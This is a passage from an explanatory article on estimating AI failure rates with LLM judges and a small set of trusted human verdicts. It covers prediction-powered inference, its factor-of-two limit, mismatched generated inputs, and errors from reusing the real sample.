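Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of replies. The standard error from the 300 trusted verdicts alone is √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or 1.26 percentage points. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 2% of replies, with the errors split evenly between the two directions. Then s − s̃ is 1 for 1% of replies, −1 for another 1% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.02. The standard error falls to √(0.02/300), or 0.82 points. The doctors would have to read about 710 replies, 2.4 times as many, to get the same standard error without the judge.

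In one such test, the judge might flag 5.2% of the 100,000 replies. Among the doctors' 300 replies, it might wrongly flag four and miss two, which makes its rate about 0.7 points too high. Subtracting that gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 6.1%. The judge's verdicts alone would have given an interval from about 5.1% to 5.3%, which ignores the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that such mistakes can matter even when a judge is highly accurate. A judge that is right on 98% of replies can still be two points off in either direction, so a true rate of 5% could appear as 3% or 7%.

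If the judge is wrong on 5% of replies, again evenly, the variance of s − s̃ is 0.05. This is slightly more than the 0.0475 from the doctors' verdicts alone, so plain PPI gains nothing. A tuned version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge gives many verdicts, the variance is then 1 − ρ² times that of the doctors' verdicts alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the doctors'. The same formula gives the benefit of prognostic adjustment in randomised trials. For the judge that is wrong on 5% of replies, ρ is 0.47 and the standard error is 1.11 points. If the judge's verdicts are useless, λ falls to about zero and the result is essentially the doctors' estimate.

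Rare failures are much harder to handle. In the earlier example, the system fails on 0.5% of replies, and the judge catches 80% of failures but flags 1% of acceptable replies. Plain PPI with 300 trusted verdicts has a standard error of 0.60 points, compared with 0.41 for the trusted verdicts alone. If the 300 replies contain five false alarms and no missed failures, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is negative. Tuning lowers the standard error to about 0.36 points, but a sample expected to contain only one or two failures is too small for the usual intervals to be reliable. There is also a 74% chance that the sample contains none of the failures the judge misses, in which case neither the correction nor its standard error reflects them.

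*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The simplest version of this idea is

failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the formula corrects the measured 1.4% to the true 0.5%. The tester can measure the catch rate on a collection of known failures instead of waiting for failures to turn up in a random sample. But those failures must be as hard to spot as the system's own. In the earlier example, the judge shares the chatbot's misconceptions and flags only 0.6% of replies. Dividing by the 80% catch rate measured on doctors' examples raises that to just 0.75%, although the chatbot fails on 2% of replies.

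### Savings in AI evaluation

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied tuned PPI to three kinds of AI model. To estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers, it used each classifier's confidence in its own answers as the automatic verdict. This raised the effective sample size, the number of trusted labels that would give the same precision on their own, by about 50%. The gain was about the same for models that predict how mutations affect a protein, with another protein model supplying the automatic verdicts. Plain PPI did worse on the proteins than the trusted labels alone.

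The gain was smaller for language models. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 human preferences between chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, hid most of them and had GPT-4o mini judge all the pairs. The effective sample size rose by 20% to 25%, and by up to 35% with other judges. With a gain of 25%, 240 human verdicts combined with the model's can give as precise an estimate as 300 human verdicts alone. This saving is useful but small relative to the number of verdicts the model supplied.

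Testers who want to know which of two systems is better can apply PPI to the difference between the systems' scores on each input. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tests this approach on six datasets from an annual machine translation competition. The share of human verdicts saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. Even an automatic score that is usually higher for the worse system can save work, because testers can tell from the human verdicts that its ranking is reversed.

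*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reports that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rule of thumb. Such a correction can make the judge less accurate. Language model judges tend to prefer long answers, so a tester might adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a set of article summaries where people also rated longer summaries more highly. The adjustment lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. PPI avoids this mistake because it measures the judge's error against human verdicts.

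The human verdicts must be right for the correction to work. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that PPI and a related method gave better estimates on average than a small number of expert labels alone, but it counted the experts' labels as the truth and notes that they can be wrong. Labelling errors matter most when failures are rare. If a system fails on 0.5% of replies and the doctors mark one acceptable reply in 200 as a failure, the corrected failure rate will be about double the true one.

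### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted verdicts needed by more than half. Here, a judge is no more accurate than the system if it is wrong at least as often as the system fails. The table shows what 300 trusted verdicts are worth with different judges when the system fails on 5% of replies and the judge's verdicts are unlimited.

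| Judge's errors | Standard error, plain PPI | Standard error, tuned PPI | Equivalent number of trusted verdicts (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1.26 points | 1.26 points | 300 |
| Wrong on 2%, evenly | 0.82 points | 0.77 points | 800 |
| Wrong on 5%, all false alarms | 1.26 points | 0.91 points | 570 |
| Wrong on 5%, evenly | 1.29 points | 1.11 points | 390 |
| Wrong on 5%, all missed failures | 1.26 points | 1.26 points | 300 |

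The factor of two can be worked out from the judge whose errors are all false alarms. That judge flags 10% of replies, half of which are failures, and every reply it passes is acceptable. The only remaining uncertainty is which flagged replies are failures, and each has a 50% chance of being one. The remaining variance per reply is therefore 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.025, about half the original 0.0475. A judge that makes the same number of errors by missing failures is less useful, because some failures are then among the many replies it passes.

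Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Larger savings occurred only when the best models judged much weaker ones. Developers most need cheap evaluation for their newest models, which are often better than any available judge.

Recognising dangerous advice can be easier than never giving it, but the safer a system becomes, the more accurate a judge has to be to avoid the limit. If a system fails on one reply in 1,000, a judge that is right 99.8% of the time still makes twice as many errors as the system. The limit doesn't apply to searching for failures, where a judge can greatly reduce the number of replies people have to read.

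### A wrong mix of inputs

PPI corrects wrong verdicts on real inputs, but not a wrong mix of generated inputs. This limit is easy to miss because the subtitle of *AutoEval Done Right* refers to "synthetic data". Only the labels in that paper are synthetic, and the images, proteins and prompts are real.

Suppose the chatbot fails on a quarter of questions about drug doses and on no others. Dose questions make up 20% of real use but only 8% of the generated questions, so the chatbot fails 5% of the time in real use and 2% of the time on the generated questions. Even a perfect judge would not fix this error. Its verdicts always match the doctors', so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 2%, whether the doctors read replies to generated questions or real ones. If they read 300 replies to real questions, they would find about 15 failures, compared with the six expected at a 2% rate.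 That difference should alert the tester, but the formula doesn't take it into account.

Boyeau and colleagues warn that their intervals may be invalid if the data don't represent the inputs a system receives in production, and they offer variants that use reweighting to correct for a known mismatch. Hoang Thanh and colleagues' bounds on a model's true error have the same problem. Even with unlimited data, their upper bound applies to an error rate weighted by how often the generator produces each kind of input, and this may differ from the error rate in use.

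The simplest solution is to run the judge on real inputs. A developer with 100,000 recorded questions and 300 trusted verdicts can use PPI as it stands and doesn't need generated questions to estimate the failure rate.

### Methods for generated inputs

Kulynych and colleagues observe that most methods with a statistical guarantee apply to real records in which some values are predicted, and that work on fully generated records has only recently begun. They point to *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which starts with many real texts, a few of them labelled by people. For each real text, a language model writes a similar new one and labels it.

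Byun and colleagues use the generated texts to judge whether the labelled sample is typical, and never count them as extra observations. Suppose they want to estimate how polite online requests are. If the texts generated from the labelled requests are more polite than those generated from the whole collection, the labelled requests are probably more polite than average too, and the method lowers the estimate. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the real and generated results are correlated. If they are unrelated, the generated texts have no effect in large samples.

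Byun and colleagues tested the method on eight regression problems, such as how expressions of uncertainty affect the politeness of a request. It had the lowest average squared error in all eight, and with very few labels it cut the error by more than half. Its intervals also kept their coverage. But the labelled texts must be a random sample of the same population as the rest, and Byun and colleagues warn that coverage may fall short when there are very few labels. The method also needs the large collection of real texts, so it can't help a tester who uses a generator because they lack real inputs.

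Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use earlier questions that have both generated and real answers, so they need no real data on the current question. They calculate the gap between the two answers to each earlier question, then shift and widen the interval for the current question to cover most of the past gaps.

One experiment tested this on 73 models from Chatbot Arena, using a model trained to predict which answer people prefer. Treating its predictions as human votes gave nominal 90% intervals that contained the actual win rate for only 19% of the models. When each model's interval was based on the gaps for the other 72, it contained the actual win rate every time and was typically 6.7 percentage points wide. All the prompts were real, so this experiment tested only generated verdicts. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 played the respondents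 in an American election survey. Intervals based on gaps from the 2016 survey contained 97% of the average ratings in 2020, compared with 3% for the uncorrected intervals, but they were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale.

The guarantee depends on what Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability, which means that the new question could just as well have been any of the earlier ones. Researchers can argue for exchangeability more easily with a repeated survey than with a new AI model that recognises tests better than its predecessors did. The guarantee also holds only on average over such questions. For a 95% interval, even the simplest version of the method needs at least 39 earlier questions, because with fewer the interval is infinitely wide. OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour are the beginning of a record of earlier questions, but they cover only three releases, and an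 unusual new model could shift the gaps for every kind of misbehaviour at once.

Tan and Zrnic also describe two other approaches. The first generates only a few answers, so that the interval stays wide enough to cover the generator's usual error. That number of answers estimates how many real respondents the language model is worth. The second, GESPI, is for researchers who have some real data on the current question, and it limits how far the generated data can shrink the interval. If the researcher accepts a 7% risk of error instead of 5%, the interval can be at most about 8% shorter than the one from the real data alone.

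### Keeping the real sample away from the generator

PPI fails without any visible sign if the tester fits the generator to the same real sample used to correct it. Suppose the tester has no other real questions and fits a generator to the 300 whose replies the doctors have read. The generator reproduces their mix exactly, and the chatbot and the judge behave the same on the copies as on the originals. The judge then flags the same share of generated replies as of the original 300. These two shares cancel in the formula, leaving the failure rate the doctors found in the 300, which has a standard error of 1.26 points. But the formula still gives a standard error of 0.82 points because it assumes the other inputs are independent of the 300, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

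Using the sample to improve the judge causes a different error. Suppose the judge misses two-fifths of failures and raises no false alarms, so it flags 3% of replies when the true failure rate is 5%. On 300 fresh replies it would miss about six failures, and the correction would add two percentage points. But if the tester has already used those 300 replies and the doctors' verdicts as examples in the judge's instructions, the judge may get them all right and still miss failures elsewhere. The correction is then zero, and the tester reports a failure rate of 3% with an interval from 2.9% to 3.1%. Bloom's developers took a similar risk when they refined their judge's instructions.

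Even choosing a single setting with the real sample can invalidate the result. Byun and colleagues compared their method with a version of PPI that adds a setting for how much to rely on generated texts. They included results with the best setting for each problem as a reference, but note that this isn't a valid procedure because it involves looking at the answers. Tan and Zrnic also require independent data for tuning when they combine an interval from real data with one from generated data.

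Cross-fitting lets a tester with only 300 trusted verdicts use all of them in the correction instead of giving up half. The tester divides them into five groups of 60, builds the judge with four groups and measures its errors on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been left out once. No judge is scored on replies used to build it. This works when a program builds the judge in the same way each time. If an engineer has read all 300 replies and rewritten the judge's instructions by hand, the doctors have to read a new sample.
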